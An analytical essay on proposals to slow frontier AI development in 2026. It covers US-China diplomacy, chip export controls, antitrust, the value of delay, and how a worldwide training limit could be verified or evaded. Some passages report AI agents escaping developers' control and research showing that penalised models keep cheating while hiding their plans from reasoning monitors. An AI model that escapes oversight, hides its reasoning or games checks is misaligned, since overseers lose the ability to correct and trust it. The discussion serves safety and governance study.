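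The releases are only weak evidence against the idea that companies follow a good example. Hassabis had backed Amodei's call in September, but Google had probably finished most of the training before Amodei made it, and Hassabis never promised to slow down alone. We also can't tell from the releases whether Google is in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that expects its rivals to race will race in either one.

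OpenAI answered Amodei's November essay with a proposal for common limits rather than a matching delay. At Meta, the chief scientist for AI signed the employees' petition, but Zuckerberg preferred to let companies regulate themselves.

Market figures from the first few weeks can't show whether Anthropic has lost ground, because any sales lost to the training delay would come in 2027. Constantin reports that the company is also holding back general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. That could reduce its sales sooner. A drop in its share of business spending would be a warning sign, but a rival's lower prices or popular new feature could cause the same drop. Tracking the same customers' spending over several quarters would give better evidence, especially about whether those who left came back once the delayed model arrived.

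ChinaTalk expects a slowdown to hurt American AI companies' revenue, but the lost sales wouldn't necessarily go to Chinese developers. Some customers would presumably keep using the models they already had.

### What Washington and Beijing say

Trump has refused to slow down. He told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, repeating the position he took at the United Nations in September (EconoTimes, 2026, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*). He has also said he is reluctant to add guardrails because he wants to preserve American leadership. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accepts talks with China but wrote that they "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

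Beijing is more open to cooperation but suspicious of American calls for a slowdown, as its September charge of fearmongering showed. The Decoder wrote that Amodei's November essay reads like a "Cold War playbook", and Chinese officials might agree, since Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps restricting China's supply of chips. President Xi Jinping called on the two countries to guard against AI's risks together and keep AI under human control, according to the state-run Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). That doesn't commit China to slowing down either, because a government can keep AI under human control at any speed.

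Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the next exchange was due by November. The two countries also agreed to open a channel to warn each other about AI incidents, although Stan notes that the White House didn't define an incident. China's foreign ministry confirmed both plans. It was cooler about Trump's new name for the technology, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

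In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggested that one likely trigger for a warning is an AI agent that breaks into computers in the other country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, told a panel that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve, because China is near enough to the US to believe it can catch up.

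Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China would also use that month's talks to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that a week later neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after a warning.

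The main result from Shenzhen was an agreement between Trump and Xi that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as Bessent described it afterwards in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This goes further than the 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement to set minimum guardrails for AI safety, but gives no detail of what they would require. Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

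None of these reported results limits how fast either country trains its models, and Bessent stressed that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". The talks could still help indirectly if warnings about incidents convinced both governments that a disaster in one country would hurt the other. They might then come to prefer a joint slowdown to winning, though each would also need a way to check that the other was complying. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

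### Chip export controls

The most common proposal for stopping China from overtaking the United States during an American slowdown is to deny it the best chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. Exporters now need a licence to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the United States, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. If the rule raised the American advantage in computing power from 16 times to 32 times, the natural lead would grow by about 3.25 months on IFP's scale.

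Export controls also push China to make its own chips. The best chip China can buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own. He thinks they are "probably many years behind". If he is right, controls could protect a slowdown that lasts a year or two, but they would be less useful for a ban with no end date.

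A deeper objection is that controls make a joint slowdown harder to negotiate. The new rule took effect on the day Trump met Xi, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States pressed ahead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the two leaders left with their disputes over chips unresolved. A long lead makes it safer for the United States to slow down, but it gives China less reason to accept a deal that would keep it in second place. American negotiators could offer to relax the controls in return for limits that inspectors can check, but that would give up part of the lead that makes slowing down safer. Trump has already suggested that China might buy Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they are no longer the best.

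### Antitrust permission and common duties

American companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise to delay new products could easily look like one. A concern for safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members, rejecting its argument that price competition would endanger the public.

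Congress could pass an antitrust exemption for safety agreements. The Justice Department can also tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, although that doesn't stop private lawsuits. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements and gives the companies that join a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it for medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic.

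Permission to coordinate is most useful in a stag hunt, where each company wants to slow down if it can be sure the others will too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each would be tempted to break the agreement after signing it. The objection from customers and smaller rivals, which Zuckerberg also raised, is that the companies would become a cartel. Leading companies that are allowed to discuss delays could also agree to delay products to keep prices high. Congress could reduce that risk by limiting the antitrust exemption to training and testing, forbidding any discussion of prices or customers, and having officials attend the meetings.

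Common legal duties solve the companies' problem more directly because they change the payoffs. If a fine takes 2 points from any company that races in the prisoner's dilemma, each company does better by slowing, whatever its rival does. When the rival slows, racing scores 2 instead of 4, which is less than the 3 for slowing too. When the rival races, racing scores 0 and slowing scores 1. Amodei wants a federal law for this reason, and UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes him as calling it "the only way to ensure widespread compliance". The White House Accord is voluntary, so it doesn't change the payoffs.

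But a slowdown that applies to every company helps whichever one is ahead when it starts, so a company that has just fallen behind has good reason to fight it. An American law also leaves Chinese developers free to continue. Lifland and colleagues accept this and would still start with a domestic slowdown, partly because they expect it to slow China too.

Some kinds of international cooperation may require domestic law first. VOA reports Triolo's view that both governments would first need to make their AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government warns the other. Without a reporting requirement, a government might have nothing to pass on, because a company may see no need to announce an incident. Google, for example, saw no need to announce its model's intrusions.

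## What would the extra time buy?

A delay helps only if people do something useful with it. In September, Amodei wrote that the pause proposals of 2023 had made little sense to him because he saw no good answer to the question "what would you do with the extra time?" He thinks there is one now, though others already thought so in 2023. Some expect a pause to make things worse, because chips and training methods would keep improving and capability could leap when training resumed.

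### Was 2023 too early?

Amodei's answer depends on his view that the models of 2023 were too weak to learn much from, whereas today's are an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argued for delay in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), three months before the open letter. She accepted that a huge effort might gain only a couple of years, but thought they could still be worth having. People would do another year or two of safety and policy work. Relations between governments change often, so each year brings a new chance to coordinate with a country that refuses today. Public opinion can also change within weeks, as it did about COVID-19 in February 2020, and a worried public might support a longer delay.

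Amodei and Grace are partly talking about different kinds of work. Nobody can study how a model deceives people until a model can do it, but legislators can write a law and agencies can hire inspectors without a stronger model to study. If a pause in 2023 had held the frontier back by a year while the EU kept to its timetable, the officials who gained enforcement powers in August 2026 would have started with the models of August 2025. If the length of the tasks models can handle doubles every four months, those models could handle tasks only an eighth as long as the August 2026 models could.

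Grace's argument is weaker if governments act mainly when something frightens them. An extra year in 2023 without an alarming incident might have produced hearings but few inspectors. Many of the 2026 proposals followed the Hugging Face breach, and a pause that delayed the breach might have delayed the proposals too.

The AI researcher Nora Belrose went further than Amodei in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), arguing that a pause would damage safety research. Developers make a system safe by watching it misbehave, changing it and watching again. A pause at GPT-4 would confine them to models that she thought they could "already align pretty well". She pointed out that before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, alignment researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on. They worked mostly on theory, much of which she considered useless or misleading. She expected a pause to bring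 another "winter", in which researchers would grow more confident in plausible but false ideas because they could not test them.

She looks at least partly right about 2023. Researchers who had only GPT-4 to study would not have seen hundreds of agents share discoveries on an improvised message board. But her argument is much weaker against a pause today, because researchers already have more misbehaviour than they can explain.

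Her optimism about alignment has held up less well. She called AI systems "white boxes", because researchers can read and change every weight, and argued that the standard training procedure is almost impossible to trick. If a model were secretly planning to kill people, she argued, training would detect the plan and make it less likely. But OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for writing down its plans to cheat, it often kept cheating without writing the plans down.

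### What advocates would do with a year

thezvi's *The Pacing of the Frontier* reproduces a list by Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who signed the July petition. Thomas wants much better interpretability (methods for working out what is happening inside a model), well-funded outside auditors with plenty of practice, stronger ways of controlling models that might misbehave, and thorough investigations of individual incidents. He would also put "tons of effort" into automating alignment research, work on how to govern superintelligence, and prepare society for biological attacks.

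Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of how a company uses extra time in practice. It is moving staff to safety work, mainly from the teams responsible for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running its models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). The company has begun to require tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and is revising its training data and reinforcement learning environments to improve alignment. UA.News reports that Anthropic has also dealt with more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and is replacing some outside software with its own.

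More time and labour fairly reliably improve security work of this kind, although the figure of 18,000 is hard to interpret without knowing how many vulnerabilities remain. By contrast, a delay before pretraining lets a company prepare to test new training data, but the company cannot see the result until the delay ends. Anthropic can try the new data on small models, but the real test is the large model whose training it has put off.

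thezvi describes Amodei's outlook as a belief that operational excellence, with a moderate amount of caution, can make AI's risks acceptable. He agrees that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. He doesn't think Anthropic's best practice comes close to what superintelligence requires, and if he is right, six weeks or even a year of such work would mostly protect people from models like the current ones.

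### How quickly does safety research work?

Nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes, but OpenAI's work in 2026 suggests that some gains take only weeks or months. The company made Astra much harder to misuse than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to its own tests, and closed several escape routes during its September pause. However, these were repairs to known kinds of fault, and the company's August repairs had not prevented the September escape.

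Interpretability is a more encouraging precedent over a longer period. In a 2025 essay, Amodei recalled that for decades most people thought it was impossible to understand what goes on inside these models, and that researchers had recently begun to make sense of some of it. That progress took years, and developers still can't verify a frontier model's intentions by inspecting it.

AI may now speed up work on oversight, so an extra year in 2026 could allow more progress than one in 2023 would have. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 designed quantum circuits for eight kinds of calculation. The model proposed a design, an automatic evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human input between rounds. Some of the results were at least ten times as efficient as published designs.

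Alignment researchers could use the same loop wherever a program can score the answer. For example, an AI could try thousands of ways to detect sabotage that researchers had planted in a piece of code. But there is no such program for the question people care about most, which is whether a model can be trusted when it is no longer being tested. An AI that optimised a stand-in for trustworthiness might learn only to produce models that pass the test. The case studies by Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that agents still struggle with open-ended research, and human review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic. Automation would probably speed up parts of Thomas's list a lot, such as building monitors and investigating incidents, but help less with the hardest parts.

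The time in which some of this research can be done may also be running out. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's written reasoning, which helped OpenAI reconstruct why July's agents acted as they did. The OpenAI experiment shows one way training can make this reasoning less honest. Pachocki of OpenAI already wants a successor to the monitors that read it, so he evidently doesn't expect them to be enough for long. This is a reason to do the research while models still write down their reasoning. What a pause covers also matters, because a company that stopped pretraining but continued reinforcement learning could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence during the pause.

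In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) calculates how much depends on the unknown speed of safety research. In his scenario, a regulator caps the monthly risk of catastrophe at roughly 1%. Without protection, the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows, so safety research would have to halve the danger 5.8 times. If a company gave all its computing power to safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months.

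In the scenario, the company has 30 months before a rival catches up, made up of 18 months for development at full speed and 12 months of delay. Seventeen months of research fit into that time only if the research is at least 57% as productive as Gan assumes. If it is less productive, no schedule can both stay under the ceiling and meet the deadline. If productivity is slightly above 57% of Gan's assumption, a company that does the safety research before developing the model lowers the total risk of catastrophe to 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

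These percentages come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data, so they are not a forecast. The calculation is useful for showing how sharply the value of delay can change. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, a year's delay would no longer be enough.

Gan also explains why a slowdown increases the total danger unless safety research improves in the meantime. Some danger comes from each advance to a stronger model, and some comes from every month that a risky model exists. A slowdown spreads the same advances over more months, so it leaves the first kind of danger unchanged and adds to the second. A pause prevents new advances while it lasts, but existing models can still do harm.

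Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland answers that making the risk very small would take many years, because people are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. Both could be right, since cutting the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8% would be a great reduction but would leave the risk far from very small.

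### The catch-up jump

Researchers often measure what goes into training a model by its effective compute, which is the number of operations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. By rough estimates, the number of operations has grown fivefold each year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute has grown about 15-fold a year.

During a pause on large training runs, factories can still make chips, and researchers can still find better methods through small experiments. When the pause ends, a company could use all of these gains in one run.

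| What the pause stops | What keeps growing | Possible step after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs | Chip supply and methods | 15-fold | 225-fold |
| Large runs and growth in chip supply | Methods | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Large runs, growth in chip supply, and research | Nothing | None | None |

A 15-fold step is one ordinary year's growth at these rates, so it would take the company only about as far as it would have got without the pause. But people would lose the models in between, each of which would have given testers a chance to notice something new. The jump is therefore a serious problem for anyone who thinks that AI becomes safe through practice on gradually stronger models, but it matters less to someone who mainly wants more years before superintelligence arrives.

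Both growth rates are uncertain. Gan puts the doubling time of training compute at six months, or fourfold growth a year. Much of the past growth came from companies buying more chips, and they might buy fewer if they couldn't use them for training. Belrose estimated that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 2.5 years, or grows about 1.3-fold a year. If spending stayed flat and only the chips improved, the one-year step would be about fourfold instead of 15-fold. But if companies kept buying chips to serve customers, they could switch those chips to training on the day the pause ended.

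The threefold figure for algorithms is close to the estimate by Ho and colleagues, whose eight-month halving time works out at 2.8-fold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) puts it at about 3.5-fold, but assumes that better algorithms come from experiments that need computing power. If so, freezing the chip supply would slow algorithmic progress too, and the middle row of the table overstates the step. The resulting delay could be long. In one illustrative forecast, slower growth in OpenAI's computing power delays AI with a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. That forecast assumes that AI doesn't set off rapid improvement through software alone. If AI instead doubled the speed of algorithmic progress, methods would improve ninefold in a year and the step in the first row would be 45-fold.

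The second half of Belrose's case against a pause was her fear that it would replace the gradual progress she expected by default with a sudden jump. She thought almost all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from such jumps, because a new system might be much smarter than all the trusted ones that people could use to check it. She calculated that better hardware alone would make AI systems 16 times faster after a ten-year pause. She also noted that existing models would get stronger during the pause, since cheaper computing lets a model try many answers and check its work.

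No large pause has tested her prediction. Growth since then suggests that she may have underestimated the step, because once spending and better methods are included, a single year could produce a step almost as large as her ten-year figure. But the same period also provides evidence against her expectation of gradual progress. METR thinks Anthropic's pace has about doubled, without a pause. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, thezvi quotes Samuel Hammond's warning that slow human work used to leave time for researchers to study one model before the next appeared, and that automated research would remove it. If he is right, sudden leaps could come without a pause, and a waiting period would be a way to restore that time.

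A graduated slowdown leaves a smaller step than a full halt of the same length, because developers use new chips and methods as they arrive. If developers could increase effective compute 15-fold a year but a rule limited them to fivefold, the step left after a year would be threefold, and testers would have seen several models along the way. A long slowdown can still leave a large step, which under that rule would reach 27-fold after three years. At the same 15-fold growth rate, a complete 60-day halt before each new model would leave a step of at most 1.6-fold, and Anthropic's six-week delay would leave one of about 1.4-fold.

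Belrose thought it would only partly help if governments ended a pause gradually, because the permitted computing power would still grow faster than it would have without the pause. She is right if the aim is to return to the old trend. To catch up over the three years after a one-year pause, a developer would have to increase its effective compute about 37-fold a year, compared with the usual 15-fold.

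But a government needn't aim to return to the old trend. Gan shows that a company can restart a year late and then follow its original path at the original speed. In his scenario computing power quadruples each year, so the company would need only an eighth of it to develop new models, instead of half. The rest could go to customers and safety research, and there would be no jump. But officials would have to keep limiting the company after the pause formally ended, while it owned many chips it would like to use. Belrose doubted that real governments would manage a careful exit, and Gan's mathematics doesn't address that problem.

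### Spending a lead now or later

A leader can give up its lead only once, so even someone who supports a pause may want to save that lead for later. Grace, who favoured slowing down, set out this argument. If the total delay available is limited and safety research works better on more advanced AI, it may be best to "use one's slowing budget later". Bostrom's advice to move quickly at first and pause near the end rests on similar reasoning.

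Gan gives reasons for and against pausing late. Research done late may be more productive, and less further development remains to make its results obsolete. But early models go unprotected in the meantime, and a late pause can't undo a disaster that has already happened.

Suppose a month of research near the danger point is worth two months today. Saving the lead until then is better than using it now only if the developer has a more than even chance of recognising the danger point and stopping in time. The record of 2026 is mixed. OpenAI acted within a day on its suspicions about Astra, but was slow to recognise what led to the July breach. A developer may be much better at noticing dangers it has written tests for than other dangers.

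A lead saved for later can also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two sides that both comply with a pause while their computing power keeps growing. At the start, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. After 24 months of compliance, it would need fewer than six. But if AI is improving faster near the danger point, a month of delay then would hold back more progress than a month of delay now.

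Grace doubted that the total delay available was fixed, since gaining one year might persuade people to grant another. The safety researcher Geoffrey Irving similarly argued, in a comment after the July breach that thezvi quotes, that nobody at a leading laboratory should be doing capabilities research, partly because one company stopping makes it easier for others to stop. If so, pausing early could increase the total delay. thezvi wasn't ready to agree with Irving, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks before.

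The case for saving the lead for later was strongest in 2023, when there was less to learn from studying the models and the danger seemed further off. Amodei now calls the current period the "most treacherous stretch of the journey", which suggests he thinks it is time to start using the lead. Someone who still wants to wait can argue that the next model will be more informative than this one. That is probably true, but it will be just as true of the model after that, so anyone who relies on this argument should say in advance what result would make them stop waiting.

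## Could a worldwide limit be verified?

Whenever a government decided to use up its lead by pausing, it would want proof that other countries had paused too. Inspectors enforcing a worldwide limit on training would have to confirm that nobody trains a model above the limit, that declared data centres do only what their owners say, and that nobody runs an undeclared data centre large enough to break the rules.

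Undeclared sites are the hardest part of verification, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of eight proposals. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even if the limit fell a long way, governments could keep monitored chips within the rules and bring new chips under monitoring, but finding hidden chips would become impractical. They considered only technical feasibility, not law, commerce or sovereignty. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable ways to check several kinds of AI agreement but expects severe political trouble over mobile AI devices in weapons. A limit on training mostly avoids that trouble because inspectors don't need to look inside weapons.

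### Finding the chips

A chip register would record who owns each advanced AI chip and where it is, starting at the factory. Registering new chips is practical because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could count nearly all new chips, and governments could halt production if the counting failed.

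Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them, but it has identified the buildings for only 15% of them, partly because it looked only for the largest sites. Some owners also have reason to hide their chips. Epoch AI's *Chip smuggling* estimates that by the end of 2025 smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China despite American export controls. The true figure could plausibly be between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

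No international register of AI chips exists yet. In the United States, the think tank CNAS (2025) proposed that exporters and owners notify the Commerce Department when a controlled chip goes abroad or changes hands. American rules from January 2026 already make chipmakers check their customers and their customers' customers, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. Records from such notices and checks could be the start of a register.

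Researchers already use satellites to find data centres without the owners' help, mainly by spotting their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten consider satellites reliable for sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but say they may miss smaller ones. At 40% of their top speed, about 3,200 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ operations in 90 days while drawing around 3 megawatts. Satellites alone therefore can't enforce a limit of 10²⁵ operations, though they would probably detect a site built to do ten times as much in the same period.

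Electricity records can also reveal a large site and roughly indicate its computing power. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation, and that nobody has published a false-alarm rate. Both methods are more useful for choosing which sites to inspect than for proving a violation.

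### Checking a declared data centre

Inspectors inside a data centre can count its chips, compare them with the register and install cameras, but they can't tell from a visit what the chips did last week. A site with 100,000 H100 chips could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations in about seven hours, so inspectors would have to stay there or leave equipment behind.

No treaty gives inspectors this kind of access to AI data centres, but the Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member country, with no right of refusal. No country has ever requested one, according to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026). *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that many of the best technical methods aren't ready but that physical access can often substitute for them. Governments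 that wanted an agreement soon would therefore have to accept more foreign inspectors in their data centres than if they waited for better equipment.

Software can do some of the monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using measurements such as power, network traffic and chip activity. If 5% of permitted jobs set off a false alarm, a site with 1,000 permitted jobs a week would produce 50 false alarms. Researchers have mostly studied ordinary users' jobs, and an owner trying to disguise a run would be harder to catch. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes work on a more direct measurement, the electric current each chip draws.

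A more ambitious method is to record what goes into and out of a group of chips and check the record later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives an outline design for a device that would do the recording. It works roughly like this:

1. The device copies the data that enters and leaves the chips.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each record, a short code that no longer matches if anyone changes the record, and the inspectors keep the fingerprints.
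3. The owner declares which program turned each input into its output.
4. Inspectors pick records at random and rerun the declared programs on a separate computer. A different output suggests a false declaration.

Random checks are likely to catch a large violation because it leaves many false records. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors rerun 500 of them, they have only a 0.7% chance of missing every false one. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes rerunning the samples on computers cut off from any network to protect the owner's secrets.

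A matching output proves that the declared program ran, but not that the treaty allows the program. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* leaves that question to others. To answer it, someone would have to examine the code, which companies regard as their most valuable secret. Records from a declared site also reveal nothing about undeclared sites. These systems are still designs and experiments, and no government relies on one to enforce a limit.

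### Evaluators and whistleblowers

Evaluators working inside a company can learn things that instruments don't record, such as what a project is for or whether managers are planning a larger run. This already happens on a small, voluntary scale, as METR's stay at Anthropic showed. Nuclear power offers a stronger precedent. Scher says the American regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every US nuclear plant since 1978. Under a worldwide limit, some of the evaluators would have to be foreign, since the Chinese government would be unlikely to trust an American nonprofit's report on an American company. Evaluators may still miss work that managers hide from them, and they can't report on a company that nobody knows about.

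Whistleblowers can reveal violations of a worldwide limit. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives informants 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. He also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families. California's SB 53 already protects some employees of AI companies who report serious dangers, but protection from dismissal would do little for someone in a secret government laboratory who risks prison.

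Whistleblowing also depends on a project needing many people. Suppose each person who knows about a secret project has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one person reports it that year is 87% if 200 people know and 18% if 20 do. If AI takes over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, and whistleblowing will become less reliable.

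### The MIRI draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), combines most of these methods. It would create a coalition led by the United States and China, whose representatives would form the first executive council. A technical body would coordinate inspections, and both countries could also investigate independently.

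| Activity | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations | Needs approval and monitoring, and may use only approved methods |
| Training below 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| More than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, in one place | Allowed only in a monitored facility |
| Research towards superintelligence, or research that would undermine inspections | Prohibited |

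The cap of 10²⁴ operations is a tenth of the Sanders–Casar threshold. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download, took about four times the cap. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train another like DeepSeek-R1. The researchers chose a low cap because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

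Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At 40% of their top speed, they would need about five years to reach the cap of 10²⁴ operations, so someone who stayed within the chip limit could hardly break it. But they could reach 10²² operations in 18 days and 2 × 10²³ in a year. The draft requires approval for runs of that size but lets people own enough chips to do them outside a monitored facility, so the treaty would depend partly on people's honesty in this middle tier.

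Governments would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. Owners would then move them into monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. Of the eight proposals Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only this one would gather chips in this way. Gathering them makes monitoring easier and lets officials cut the power to a whole site if they can't establish what the chips are doing.

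Members would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could use "other means at their disposal" to disrupt the work, which the researchers compare to past interventions against countries that broke arms-control agreements. Members would first deny chips and chip-making machines to countries outside the treaty, then treat them similarly if they tried to build superintelligence. The researchers accept that a country that kept its chips could leave the agreement and resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and factories might delay that by a decade or more, but would also take away the AI that people use today.

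Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now. That seems plausible for very large training runs, provided both governments let inspectors in. The claim is less convincing for small hidden sites, because a run of 10²⁴ operations needs only about 320 H100s for 90 days.

### How a fixed limit erodes

A fixed cap on training compute allows stronger models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use a threefold improvement a year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train would take a ninth as many after two years, or about 1.1 × 10²⁴. If AI-assisted research raised the improvement to sixfold a year, the same model would take one thirty-sixth as many after two years, or about 2.8 × 10²³.

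The next table shows how this affects the search for hidden sites. Epoch AI estimates that computing power equal to 660,000 H100s has been smuggled into China, and the last column shows how many clusters that could supply if it were divided evenly. This is an upper limit, since many of the chips are probably in large groups.

| Yearly improvement | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run | Power | Possible clusters |
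|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3 MW | 200 |
| 3-fold | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 0.4 MW | 1,800 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²³ | 90 | 0.1 MW | 7,300 |

A cluster in the last row uses less electricity than a typical American supermarket, so searching for one from the air would be nearly hopeless. The 16-chip rule would also become less effective over time. Work that now takes 16 chips five years would take them about seven months after two years of threefold annual improvement, or less than two months if the annual improvement were sixfold.

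If officials kept lowering the cap to keep pace, they would eventually have to regulate ordinary computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally undesirable and perhaps impossible. Progress can also be sudden. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. If officials reviewed the cap once a year, it might be badly out of date for months after such a discovery.

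This is why the MIRI draft restricts research as well as training. Scher guesses informally that making frontier research a crime would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its former level. If progress slowed in proportion, two years of improvement would take at least twenty. Progress might slow by less, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the best ideas. Still, even a partly effective restriction could keep a compute cap useful for much longer.

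### Why research is harder to check than training

A large training run needs thousands of chips working together for weeks, but developing a better training method may take only a few. Scher cites a study that found that about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took fewer than 8 H100 chips to develop. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. The MIRI draft would let people keep 16 such chips without monitoring.

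Some research is easier to detect because it needs more chips. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important improvements show their full benefit only at scale, so researchers who wanted to be sure of a method would have to test it on more chips. Probably only tens of thousands of people are able to advance the frontier, so governments could interview many of them. Scher lists 28 possible methods in all, including search warrants, automated review of companies' code, and tests for models that have improved without an explanation. He acknowledges that some aren't ready and that some may prove undesirable.

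AI-led research removes some of these advantages. Inspectors can interview a person, but AI systems can be copied in large numbers, and small ones can run on ordinary computers. An AI that designs a better training method may also do nothing that looks like training. It reads, writes code and answers questions, much like an AI helping a bank with its software. Both may run in the same data centre, and inspectors can't tell them apart with meters that count operations.

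To enforce a rule such as Amodei's waiting period, an auditor would therefore have to know what a model was working on. Lifland and colleagues say that auditors would need to identify which interactions involve automated AI research. Inside one cooperative company, auditors could check which models its researchers use and read samples of the work. Worldwide, either auditors would have to read some of what customers ask AI systems to do, or the most capable models would have to run only where somebody can watch them. Scher notes that closely monitoring an AI raises fewer legal and moral objections than closely monitoring a person, but the customers using it would still lose some privacy.

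### AI 2040: Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario subtitled "Plan A", takes the second approach. The AI Futures Project presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Plan A would let frontier training continue under a capability ceiling that the two countries raised jointly, whereas the MIRI draft would stop it until the danger had passed.

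The physical controls are similar. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a writer who contributed to the scenario, says the two governments would control the supply of new chips, find the existing ones and move them to data centres that both countries could audit. He says the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the first equipment would cost several billion dollars, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

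Frontier training and AI-led research would take place only in research data centres that log their activity. Other data centres could serve customers but would run only approved models. An inspector could then check where a model was running before having to judge what it was doing, which would make AI-led research easier to recognise.

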